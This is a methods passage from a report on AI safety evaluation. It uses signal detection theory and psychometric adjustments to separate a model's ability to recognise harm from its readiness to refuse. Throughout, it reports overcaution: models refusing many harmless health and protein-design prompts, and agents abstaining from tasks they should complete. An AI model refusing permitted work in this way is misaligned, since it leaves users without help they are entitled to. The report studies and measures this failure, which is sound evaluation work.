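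*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures both over-refusal and the quality of safe completions. Its 31,920 prompts are all harmless but close to the boundary with harmful ones, and they cover seven areas of health, such as self-harm and medical misinformation. A good reply gives safe, general guidance without detail that someone could use to do harm. Among the 30 models tested, those optimised for safety frequently refused up to 80% of the hardest prompts, while specialised medical models often gave up safety for usefulness.

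Such a test can penalize replies for withholding too much or for giving too much, even though every prompt in it is harmless. The grader has to read the replies' content to catch both failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored the same benchmark with a phrase search, which detects refusals but can't distinguish good guidance from dangerous detail.

Content grading depends on the judge scoring replies correctly, which is difficult. In Hashemzadeh and colleagues' control, even bare refusals received middling marks for informativeness. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges differed mostly over partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that began with a safety warning, which are the replies that content grading is supposed to handle better than a count of refusals.

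### Reporting the two rates side by side

With any grading method, reporting the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal separately shows which kind of error a model makes, while a single total hides it.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) plots how often 72 models carried out harmful instructions for a robot that looks after patients against how often they refused paired harmless ones. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. The rank correlation between the two rates was −0.099. A trade-off between safety and over-refusal would make it strongly negative. With 72 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.32 to 0.14, so a trade-off as strong as the 0.77 in Deniz and colleagues' data is very unlikely here.

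The paper concludes that indiscriminate refusal does not explain why some models have low violation rates. A correlation can't establish this, since weak models may again be masking a trade-off, and a relation that holds on average may not hold for a particular model. The individual rates are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both more than other Claude models. The Claude models were among the safest by violation rate, so a table of those rates alone would not have revealed these refusals.

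## Separating the ability to recognise harm from the readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory can turn a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests into separate estimates of how well it recognises harm and how readily it refuses. Psychologists can apply the theory wherever people have to tell two kinds of stimulus apart, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In a hearing test, for example, a person says whether a recording contains a faint tone or only noise. Someone who says "yes" at the slightest suspicion catches more tones than a hesitant listener with equally good ears, but also reports more tones that aren't there.

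A refusal corresponds to that "yes". The theory assumes that each request produces an impression of harm in the model, which can be pictured as a number, and that the model refuses when the number exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests produce higher numbers on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, a question about killing in a video game may produce a higher number than a politely worded request for a poison.

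In the standard version, the numbers in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two means is the model's sensitivity, d′. The signed distance of the refusal threshold from the midpoint between the means is c, and a model with a negative c refuses more readily than one with c = 0.

A refused harmful request is a hit, and a refused harmless request is a false alarm. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

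d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point z(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In this model, z(H) is how far the harmful mean lies above the threshold. z(F) is the same measure for the harmless mean, and it is usually negative because that mean usually lies below the threshold. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels the threshold and leaves the distance between the means.

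The table shows three invented models.

| Model | d′ | c | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Average of the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Over-cautious | 2 | −1 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Better at recognising harm | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% | 93% |

On a test with only harmful requests, the over-cautious model scores highest, although it recognises harm no better than the ordinary model and worse than the third. Averaging the scores on harmful and harmless requests ranks the third model first, as it should, but also puts the over-cautious and ordinary models ten points apart even though their sensitivity is the same. In the report's opening example, the model that refused 95 harmful and 3 harmless requests has a d′ of about 3.5 and a c of 0.1. The model that refused 97 harmful and 60 harmless requests has a d′ of 1.6 and a c of −1.1.

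The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests in each group. A model that refuses 100 out of 100 harmful requests gets a corrected rate of 100.5/101, or 99.5%, and a z of 2.58. With 10 out of 10, the corrected rate is 95.5% and z is 1.69. In simulations, this correction always underestimated d′, but was less biased than the main alternative, which changes only the extreme rates.

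Signal detection theory treats caution as a low threshold for refusal, so a cautious model still refuses the worst-looking requests first. But a model can also refuse regardless of what is asked. Suppose the ordinary model in the table starts refusing 40% of all requests at random. It then refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 50% of the harmless ones, and its d′ falls from 2 to 1.3, although its judgement hasn't changed. Random refusals therefore reduce d′, while a lower threshold leaves it unchanged. Testing models on plainly harmless requests can distinguish the two kinds of caution, because a model that refuses at random will refuse many of those too.

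### Agents that should sometimes stop

The same calculation works for abstention, where a hit is abstaining from a task the model should not carry out and a false alarm is abstaining from one it should. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as email, file systems and booking services.

The researchers built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the data. In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding pass for a particular booking code and save the ticket. In the other version, the user omits the code, and the inbox contains several boarding passes. In another task, the user asks for a nonstop flight with at least one stop. Some problems appear only after the agent has started work, for example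 when a necessary tool keeps failing or a record turns out to be marked confidential.

Language models generated the tasks and environments, so the quality of the pairs needed checking. Three of the researchers rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed, and three outsiders gave the same rating to 92.5% to 95% of another 40 pairs.

To abstain correctly, an agent must say that it is refusing or ask for clarification. If the task would change something, such as by deleting a file, the agent must also not take the critical action. A log of the agent's actions shows whether it took that action, and GPT-5.4 judges the reply. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

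None of the 17 models got as many as 60% of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others.

The top two models reached almost the same score with different combinations of d′ and c. Here a positive c means the agent leans towards acting. Liu and colleagues calculated d′ and c from the judge's reading of the replies alone, and the last two columns follow from these values.

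| Model | Pairs correct | d′ | c | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 2.06 | 0.56 | 68% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 1.73 | 0.01 | 80% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 1.63 | 0.29 | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 1.37 | 0.13 | 71% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 1.27 | 0.49 | 56% | 13% |
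| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 1.49 | 0.85 | 46% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 1.32 | 0.76 | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.99 | 0.54 | 48% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are about equally good at telling tasks that call for abstention from tasks that don't. Opus would still score 14 points higher on a test made only of tasks that call for abstention, because it has a lower threshold for abstaining.

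Liu and colleagues used the decomposition to test whether all agents have the same sensitivity and differ only in how eager they are to act. They rejected this because d′ ranges from 0.99 to 2.06 and the confidence intervals for the lowest and highest values don't overlap. The agents therefore differ in judgement as well as in caution.

### What changed between model versions

DeepSeek's models showed the clearest change of threshold between versions. From V3.2 to V4 Pro, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while c rose by 0.27, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.41. The newer model abstained on fewer of the tasks that called for it, which could easily be mistaken for a loss of judgement. Liu and colleagues think training that rewards action would explain the shift, though they have no direct evidence about how DeepSeek trained the models.

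GPT-5.5 had a higher d′ than GPT-5.4 and leaned more towards acting. Liu and colleagues also describe d′ as rising across generations of Claude and Gemini, but the Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) differ in product tier as well as release. Between Sonnet and Opus, the intervals for d′ overlap heavily (1.41 to 1.87 and 1.51 to 1.98) while those for c do not, so that difference looks more like a change of threshold.

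The value of c can fall even when a model is no more likely to refuse ordinary tasks. It is 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes the stronger model seem more cautious, yet both abstain on about 6% of the tasks they should carry out. c is measured from the midpoint between the means for ordinary and harmful tasks. When d′ rises, the means move apart and the midpoint moves away from the ordinary tasks, so a threshold that stays in the same place relative to those tasks has a lower c. Anyone who reads c as caution should therefore look at the false-alarm rate too.

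The value of c also depends on what counts as abstaining. On tasks that called for abstention, Kimi K2.5 silently stopped before the critical action in 37.6% of its runs. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. Under that scoring, the model's c is 0.53, which makes it look inclined to act. If silent stops received full credit as abstentions, its share of correct pairs would rise from 33.5% to 57.6%.

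Finally, the threshold belongs partly to the software around the model. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 to a different agent program, it completed 6.6 points fewer of the tasks it should have completed and abstained correctly on 13.2 points more of the others. GPT-5.5 hardly changed when they did the same with it. (The Opus comparison also changed the service that hosted the model.)

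### Refusals in biological research

Differences in threshold can be much larger than these when the request touches on a dangerous subject. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein design, a field where researchers increasingly use language models to run other software. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set repeats the same kind of task with a benign target, a borderline target and a target they class as dual-use (useful both for research and for causing harm). The three targets might be an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of three other models labelled the replies.

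A separate set of 15 prompts asks outright for help making something more harmful, with no research purpose. The researchers keep the wording private and expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the time.

Nine models on the public leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* meet that standard. They refuse between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the benign prompts. The paper includes eight of these models. The ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, joined the leaderboard later, under a judging panel with two new members, and its 57% refusal rate doesn't affect the range.

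Weidener and colleagues summarise how well a model discriminates with Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

J = H − F

J is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. F is 1 minus the share of harmless requests answered, so J is the sum of the scores on the two halves of a two-sided test, minus 1. The table gives J twice, once with the dual-use prompts as the harmful half and once with the clearly dangerous ones.

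| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly dangerous refused | J, dual-use | J, clearly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
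| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more prompts than any other model and barely distinguished among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks near the top or well down the list, depending on which harmful prompts are used. It may treat the dual-use prompts as legitimate research, which is defensible because they keep a research context.

J doesn't assume normal distributions, but it still depends on the threshold. In the invented example, the ordinary and over-cautious models have the same d′, but their J values are 0.68 and 0.48.

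One of the paper's main findings is that, between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100% and J fell by 65%. Weidener and colleagues call this a decline in calibration, not an improvement in safety. They are right that users lost something and that the test shows no gain in return. But a lower threshold for refusing could have produced all these figures on its own, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and that rate could not rise.

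Opus 4.6 refused all the borderline prompts except some that asked for scripts to process data on dangerous pathogens, so only the scripting prompts left room for refusals to rise. The published rates imply that refusals of these prompts rose from about 20% to about 64% in Opus 4.7. That is a shift of 1.2 in z units, the same as on the benign prompts. A change of threshold would move both groups equally, whereas a loss of sensitivity would bring them closer together. The result therefore favours a change of threshold, but the evidence is slight because there are only five scripting prompts.

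The refusal threshold may lie outside the model. All of Claude's refusals of the clearly dangerous prompts were blocks by a content filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret their results as describing each company's whole service, not the model alone.

### Correlating sensitivity and threshold separately

Signal detection theory suggests a direct way to find out why safety scores correlate. On a test with only harmful requests, a model's hit rate in z units is

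z(H) = d′/2 − c

so a model can score well through high sensitivity or a low threshold. A researcher could estimate d′ and c for the same models in several domains, then correlate the d′ values across domains and do the same for the c values. If blanket caution explains the correlations among safety scores, a model with a low threshold in one domain should have a low threshold in the others. If the models share a general ability to recognise when they should hold back, their d′ values should correlate instead. Both could be true.

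The figures for the 17 agents give some idea of what is at stake. Across those models, d′ and c each have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the correlation between them is −0.01. Because d′ enters the hit rate at half strength, the threshold accounts for about 78% of the variance in z(H) and sensitivity for about 22%. If two tests had this same spread, and sensitivity on one were unrelated to the threshold on the other, their hit rates would correlate at

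0.78 × (correlation of the thresholds) + 0.22 × (correlation of the sensitivities)

Even perfectly correlated sensitivities would then produce a correlation of only 0.22, while thresholds that correlated at 0.7 would produce 0.55 by themselves. The percentages behind these figures come from 17 models on one test, and they depend on measuring the threshold from the midpoint. When measured from the mean of the ordinary tasks instead, the threshold correlates with d′ at about 0.46, and part of the variance cannot be attributed to either alone, as Chapman and Bock found with the F-scale.

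The same reasoning changes how to read the correlations between refusals of harmful and harmless requests, which ranged from near zero to 0.89 in earlier studies. Differences in threshold push the two rates in the same direction, and differences in sensitivity push them in opposite directions. If d′ and c are unrelated across models and r is the correlation between z(H) and z(F), the threshold's share of the variance in z(H) is

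(1 + r)/2

That share would be 88% with a correlation of 0.77, like the one in Deniz and colleagues' data, and still about half with a correlation near zero, like the one Al Hasan and Biswas found. These percentages are rough because both studies used the rates themselves or their ranks rather than z values, and counted some safe answers as well as refusals.

Even if the refusal threshold accounts for a large share of the results on one test, that does not establish blanket caution, because a model could have a low threshold for questions about pathogens and an ordinary one for everything else.

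No study appears to have made this comparison across harmlessness, honesty and robustness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) comes closest. It measures when language models choose to act, comparing 18 models on its own test and four existing benchmarks. Models' sensitivity on its test correlated with their sensitivity on three of the four benchmarks, at about 0.65 to 0.70. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.65 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.86, but the result is some evidence of a shared ability.

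The thresholds, which matter more for blanket caution, were harder to compare. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* concludes that c cannot be compared across the outside benchmarks. Even within its own test, replacing the paper's measures with d′ and c changed the ranking of models by threshold (0.77 agreement) much more than the ranking by sensitivity (0.99). Dividing c by d′ raised the threshold agreement to 0.99.

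A full comparison would need two-sided tests in every domain. Such tests already exist for harmlessness. The data released with *OR-Bench* include 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts for each of 26 models, enough to calculate both quantities, although the models are old and refusals were identified by a phrase search. AbstentionBench covers the part of honesty that concerns admitting ignorance, with both answerable and unanswerable questions. MASK would need prompts on which withholding a claim is wrong. A robustness test would need harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones.

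### Unequal spread and single measurements

The formulas for d′ and c assume that perceived harm varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. This may well be false, because a set of harmful requests can range from blatant to heavily disguised, while the harmless prompts in a test such as OR-Bench-Hard all lie close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

Measuring H and F at several thresholds and plotting z(H) against z(F) tests the assumption. The points should fall on a straight line whose slope s is the standard deviation of the harmless group divided by that of the harmful group, so equal spread gives a slope of 1.

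Cacioli (2026) ran this check on factual questions in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. Three small models answered at seven randomness settings, and Cacioli used the probability each model gave its own answer to separate correct from incorrect answers. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. It was only 0.5 to 0.65 for the two models trained to follow instructions, compared with typically about 0.8 in studies of human memory. These results concern confidence in facts, not refusals, so the slope for impressions of harm could differ.

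Unequal spread can make a cautious model appear worse at recognising harm. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and a model refuses 82% of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 1.9. If it lowers its threshold until it refuses half of the harmless requests, it will refuse 93% of the harmful ones, and its d′ will drop to 1.5 even though its impressions of harm are unchanged. If some models are cautious in every domain, their d′ will be too low on every test with a slope like this, and the d′ values will correlate across domains for a reason unrelated to a shared ability.

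An alternative measure, d_a, corrects for this when the slope is known:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

In the example, it comes to 1.8 at both thresholds. (Cacioli prints the formula with s multiplying z(H), which is right only if s is the inverse ratio.)

Most studies report only one pair of rates for each model, which is not enough to estimate a slope. Some researchers use A′ instead of d′. A′ is an area calculated from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and they believe that it and its companion B″ assume nothing about distributions. *Triangles in ROC Space* (1996) disputes this, pointing out that B″ also follows from a detection-theory model.

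Collecting more points is a better solution. A tester can vary the system prompt, as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) did in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, or read the probability of refusal directly if the model's developer makes it available. The tester can use such graded scores to calculate the area under the curve of H against F, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This area doesn't depend on any threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, sensitivity still correlated with two of the outside benchmarks, at 0.70 and 0.81, when measured by this area instead of d′.

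### Easy prompts and hard ones

Near 0% and 100%, z magnifies small differences in refusal rate. A model that refuses 196 of 200 harmful requests has a z(H) of 2.05, and one that refuses 199 has 2.58, so three prompts add half a unit to d′. At 100%, the correction determines z(H), and the value depends more on the number of prompts than on the model. Many published scores on harmful requests are in this range, so researchers can't use them to estimate d′ reliably. Reliable estimates require prompts that some models answer and others refuse.

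Selecting such prompts lowers d′, because d′ depends on how far apart the two groups of requests are. In the *RefusalBench* results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a d′ of about 0.8 when the harmful prompts are the dual-use ones and 3.5 when they are the clearly dangerous ones, with the same benign prompts in both cases. So comparing d′ values from different tests can't show which model has better judgement.

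*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports a similar drop in a different ability. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then responded to the same requests in a fresh conversation. A hit was a correctly predicted refusal. Overall, d′ ranged from 2.4 to 3.5, but it was lower on requests the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 1.78 on requests the model consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. Part of this drop follows from how Gondil defined the groups, since inconsistent behaviour is hard for anyone to predict.

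Differences in difficulty distort correlations across models less. If every model answers the same prompts in a domain, making the harmful half easier for all of them by the same amount raises every d′ equally and leaves the correlation with another domain unchanged. The correlation does change if the prompts are easier for some models than for others. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of the dual-use prompts but only 11% of the clearly dangerous ones. Some of the gap may come from scoring, because the panel of judges counted indirect refusals of the dual-use prompts and a phrase search scored the others. If the rest is real, the model's refusals don't follow the researchers' ranking of harm, and a single threshold can't describe them.

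## Adjusting correlations for caution statistically

Signal detection measures require a two-sided test in every domain, but analysts often have only one published score for each model on each test. They can still check whether two safety scores correlate among equally cautious models. The simplest way is to calculate a partial correlation, using each model's rate of refusing harmless requests as the measure of caution.

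Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the two safety scores, and let r₁ₘ and r₂ₘ be their correlations with the over-refusal rate M. Then:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₘr₂ₘ) / √((1 − r₁ₘ²)(1 − r₂ₘ²))

This is the correlation that would remain if the analyst predicted each score from M, subtracted the predictions and correlated the remainders.

In the earlier example, two scores correlated at 0.49 only because each had a loading of 0.7 on caution. If M measured caution perfectly, it would correlate with each score at 0.7. The numerator would then be 0.49 − 0.7² = 0, so the adjustment would correctly remove the whole correlation.

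Now suppose M correlates with caution at 0.8 and the rest of it is noise. It correlates with each score at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the partial correlation is

(0.49 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.26

About half of the correlation remains after adjustment, even though the models share nothing but caution. A positive adjusted correlation therefore doesn't prove that the models share any other disposition.

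### Noise in the measure of caution

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather, to illustrate the problem. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33. Across 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, a false partial correlation appeared in 92%.

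Collecting more data makes this error more likely. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the leftover correlation, so it is more likely to be statistically significant. With 24 models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.26 runs from about −0.17 to 0.61, and a careful analyst would draw no conclusion. With 134 independent models, it runs from 0.09 to 0.41, which excludes zero.

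If the analyst knows what share ρ of the variance in M comes from caution, and the rest is noise, a corrected formula removes the error:

corrected partial correlation = (ρr₁₂ − r₁ₘr₂ₘ) / √((ρ − r₁ₘ²)(ρ − r₂ₘ²))

In the example, ρ is 0.8², or 0.64, and the corrected correlation is 0. But ρ is hard to estimate. Repeating the over-refusal test shows only how consistent its results are, and a model that misreads the word "kill" will probably misread it every time. If repeated runs correlated at 0.95 and the analyst used that figure for ρ, the corrected correlation would be 0.24, close to the uncorrected 0.26.

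It is more honest to calculate how poor the measure of caution would have to be for caution to explain everything. The corrected correlation reaches zero when ρ equals r₁ₘr₂ₘ/r₁₂. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with each other at 0.89, and with refusals on OR-Bench-Hard at 0.72 on average. The ordinary partial correlation is 0.77, which suggests that most of the link between the two harmfulness tests has nothing to do with caution. But the corrected correlation reaches zero at a ρ of 58%, the same figure found earlier for a single common cause. If caution makes up only 58% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard refusals, it could account for the whole 0.89 correlation.

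### When over-refusal measures something else

The remaining variance in over-refusal is probably not all noise. A model that can't tell killing a process from killing a person will refuse more harmless requests, and it may also miss more disguised harmful ones. In that case, poor recognition of harm would raise over-refusal but lower the safety scores, while caution raises both.

Let G be an ability to recognise harm that two safety tests share, and let it be unrelated to caution C:

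S₁ = 0.5G + 0.7C + E₁

S₂ = 0.5G + 0.7C + E₂

M = 0.8C − 0.6G

The scores correlate at 0.74, and caution contributes 0.49 of that. Adjusting for a perfect measure of caution would give a partial correlation of 0.49. But M correlates with each score at only 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26, because the effects of caution and recognition partly cancel. Adjusting for M therefore gives 0.72, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that caution contributes little to the correlation.

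The refusal threshold c from signal detection theory would be a better control, since it separates readiness to refuse from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The analyst should calculate c from requests that don't contribute to either safety score. Otherwise, a chance refusal of a harmful request would affect both the score and the control.

The opposite mistake is over-adjustment, which removes variance that the tests really share. Suppose G is now a disposition to avoid harm, and training that strengthens it also makes models more cautious, so that G and C correlate at 0.8. Adjusting for caution then removes most of the disposition's variance, even if caution is measured perfectly. The disposition's contribution to the covariance falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.09, and the partial correlation is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.26) = 0.26.

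The noisy measure gave the same value when the models shared no disposition. The unadjusted correlations differ (0.83 here, 0.49 in that case), but an analyst who doesn't know the loadings can't tell from this difference which case applies.

Over-refusal may also be a disposition in its own right, if it reflects how much effort developers put into helpfulness. Differences in that effort can produce the same three correlations as blanket caution, so the partial correlation is the same under either explanation.

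### Measuring each disposition in several ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a check that doesn't require a measure of caution. They argued that every test score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method the test uses. To separate the two, a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table.

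They wanted two measures of the same trait to correlate clearly above zero even when the methods differ. That correlation should exceed those between measures that share neither trait nor method and, ideally, those between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

One of their examples closely resembles the question about a common safety trait. Burwen and Campbell interviewed 57 people about their attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses. The two attitudes correlated at 0.64, as one would expect if people had a general attitude towards authority. Burwen and Campbell also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. When one attitude came from the interview and the other from the checklist, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08. The interview and checklist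 measures of attitude towards the boss correlated at −0.10. The checklist was not very reliable, which accounts for some of the drop, but Campbell and Fiske found no evidence of a general attitude towards authority.

For AI safety, a matrix could cover harmlessness, honesty and robustness:

| Disposition | Refusal count | Forced choice | Graded content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Share of harmful requests declined | Chooses the safer of two finished replies | Amount of safe, useful help in the reply |
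| Honesty | Share of pressure prompts that draw no lie, with evasions counted as honest | Chooses the true statement of two | Amount of true, relevant information in the reply |
| Robustness | Share of disguised harmful requests declined | Chooses the safer of two replies to a disguised request | Amount of safe, useful help in reply to a disguised request |

Caution should have little effect on the forced-choice tests, because the model can't decline. It raises refusal counts, and it lowers content grades if the judge follows the rule to penalize bare refusals. Hashemzadeh and colleagues' judge did not follow that rule.

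The nine scores have 36 pairwise correlations. The next table shows the expected result if the three dispositions are real but separate, if one common disposition underlies them all, and if the scores reflect little except caution.

| Correlation between | Number | Separate dispositions | One common disposition | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same disposition, different methods | 9 | High | High | Near zero if one is forced choice, otherwise negative |
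| Different dispositions, both refusal counts | 3 | Low | High | High |
| Different dispositions, both forced choice | 3 | Low | High | Near zero |
| Different dispositions, both graded content | 3 | Low | High | High |
| Different dispositions, different methods | 18 | Low | High | Near zero if one is forced choice, otherwise negative |

The refusal counts alone can't distinguish between the last two columns. Campbell and Fiske complained that psychologists mostly published tables of this kind, with several traits and a single method, which concealed how strongly the method affected the results. The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed use several scoring methods, but no benchmark measures the same disposition by more than one method, so differences in method are hard to separate from differences in content.

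Forced choice is an imperfect standard too. A model may recognise the safer reply and still write the dangerous one when asked. More capable models will probably do better on all the forced-choice tests, which would make those scores correlate for reasons unrelated to safety. Models can also favour whichever option comes first, as Llama-3.1-8B apparently did in Braun's study. Randomising the order would correct for that bias, but not for differences in capability.

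Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits that theory says are unrelated. Harmlessness and robustness are a poor pair because both concern harmful requests. Honesty is more useful because a model could plausibly refuse to help with a poisoning and still lie in a press statement.

### Models with a separate style factor

Researchers who have answers to individual items can estimate caution along with the dispositions. *Modeling Acquiescence in Measurement Models for Two Balanced Sets of Items* (Billiet and McClendon, 2000) developed this approach for acquiescence. It used at least two unrelated concepts, each measured by a balanced set of items (equal numbers worded in each direction), and added one style factor that affected all the items. Because the concepts are unrelated, a factor common to all the sets is unlikely to reflect the content of any one of them.

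Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman's random-intercept model of 2006 has a similar form. Swatton (2024), in *Agree to agree*, sets out the equation, which one can adapt to refusals:

xᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ records how far model i refuses item j, whether or not refusing is correct. The disposition is θᵢ, caution is aᵢ and eᵢⱼ is noise. The analyst fixes the variance of the disposition at 1 and estimates its loading λⱼ separately for each item. For caution, the analyst fixes the loading at 1 on every item and estimates the variance. The name comes from aᵢ, which shifts a model's starting level (its intercept) by the same amount on all items. de la Fuente and Abad (2020), in *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, note that this is equivalent to adding a factor that is unrelated to the dispositions and has equal positive loadings.

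If θ is the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, λⱼ is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. Caution increases refusals of both. θ and caution then correspond roughly to d′ and −c in signal detection theory.

The test needs both harmful and harmless requests to separate the disposition from caution. Suppose the disposition's loadings all have size λ, and let v be the variance of caution. The covariance between refusals of two harmful requests is λ² + v. If it is 0.5, the disposition might contribute 0.3 and caution 0.2, or the disposition 0.1 and caution 0.4, and we can't tell which by adding more harmful requests. The covariance between refusals of a harmful and a harmless request is −λ² + v. If that is −0.1, adding the two equations gives v = 0.2 and subtracting them gives λ² = 0.3.

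When loadings differ among items, software may find a unique solution even if all the test's items are keyed in the same direction. Swatton warns that this is no reason to think the extra factor has captured the response style, because we can't tell from the answers who agrees out of habit.

The same algebra gives a rough result for the 134 models if we treat HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as three items, each scored for refusal. Refusals correlate at 0.89 between the two harmful tests and at 0.72 on average between a harmful and a harmless test. The variance of caution is then (0.89 + 0.72)/2, or about 0.81, and the variance of the disposition is (0.89 − 0.72)/2, or about 0.09. Caution accounts for roughly 90% of the correlation between the harmful tests. With caution removed, the two harmful tests' scores correlate at 0.44.

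This gives three different answers for the same data:

| Assumption about refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Adjusted correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| They measure caution perfectly | 0.77 |
| Caution raises them as much as refusals of harmful requests, and the ability to recognise harm lowers them | 0.44 |
| Caution accounts for 58% of their variance, and the rest is noise | 0 |

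The middle assumption is the most realistic about recognition, but it also counts any trade-off between developers' priorities as caution. The correlations can't show which assumption is right.

### Unequal loadings and borrowed items

Fixing every style loading at 1 means assuming that caution affects all items equally. Navarro-Gonzalez, Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *SIREN*, call this assumption "generally unrealistic" for questionnaires. It is probably even less realistic for safety tests, since caution matters mostly on borderline requests.

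The error may not matter much for the correlation between dispositions. de la Fuente and Abad simulated questionnaires with two content factors and a style factor whose loadings differed by up to 0.2 between the two directions. When the difference was largest, the random-intercept model's typical error in the style loadings rose from 0.016 to 0.104, but its error in the correlation between the content factors rose only from 0.041 to 0.044. However, a difference of 0.2 is modest, and items that nearly every model refuses could create a larger one.

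Navarro-Gonzalez and colleagues instead estimate a separate style loading for each item, remove the style and analyse what is left. This method requires the content loadings to sum to roughly zero. If they don't, the estimated style includes some of the content, and removing the style also removes that content, which is another form of over-adjustment. For example, an analyst might estimate caution from each model's average refusal rate over three harmful requests for every harmless one. If the content loadings all have size λ, that average contains caution plus λ/2 times the disposition.

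Many safety tests have no harmless items. Swatton faced a similar problem with a British political survey in which every economic statement expressed a left-wing view and every social one an authoritarian view. He borrowed items from another scale that the same people had answered, such as one with statements both for and against the idea that one person's gain is another's loss. He used the borrowed items to identify the style factor, which he applied to the political items as well.

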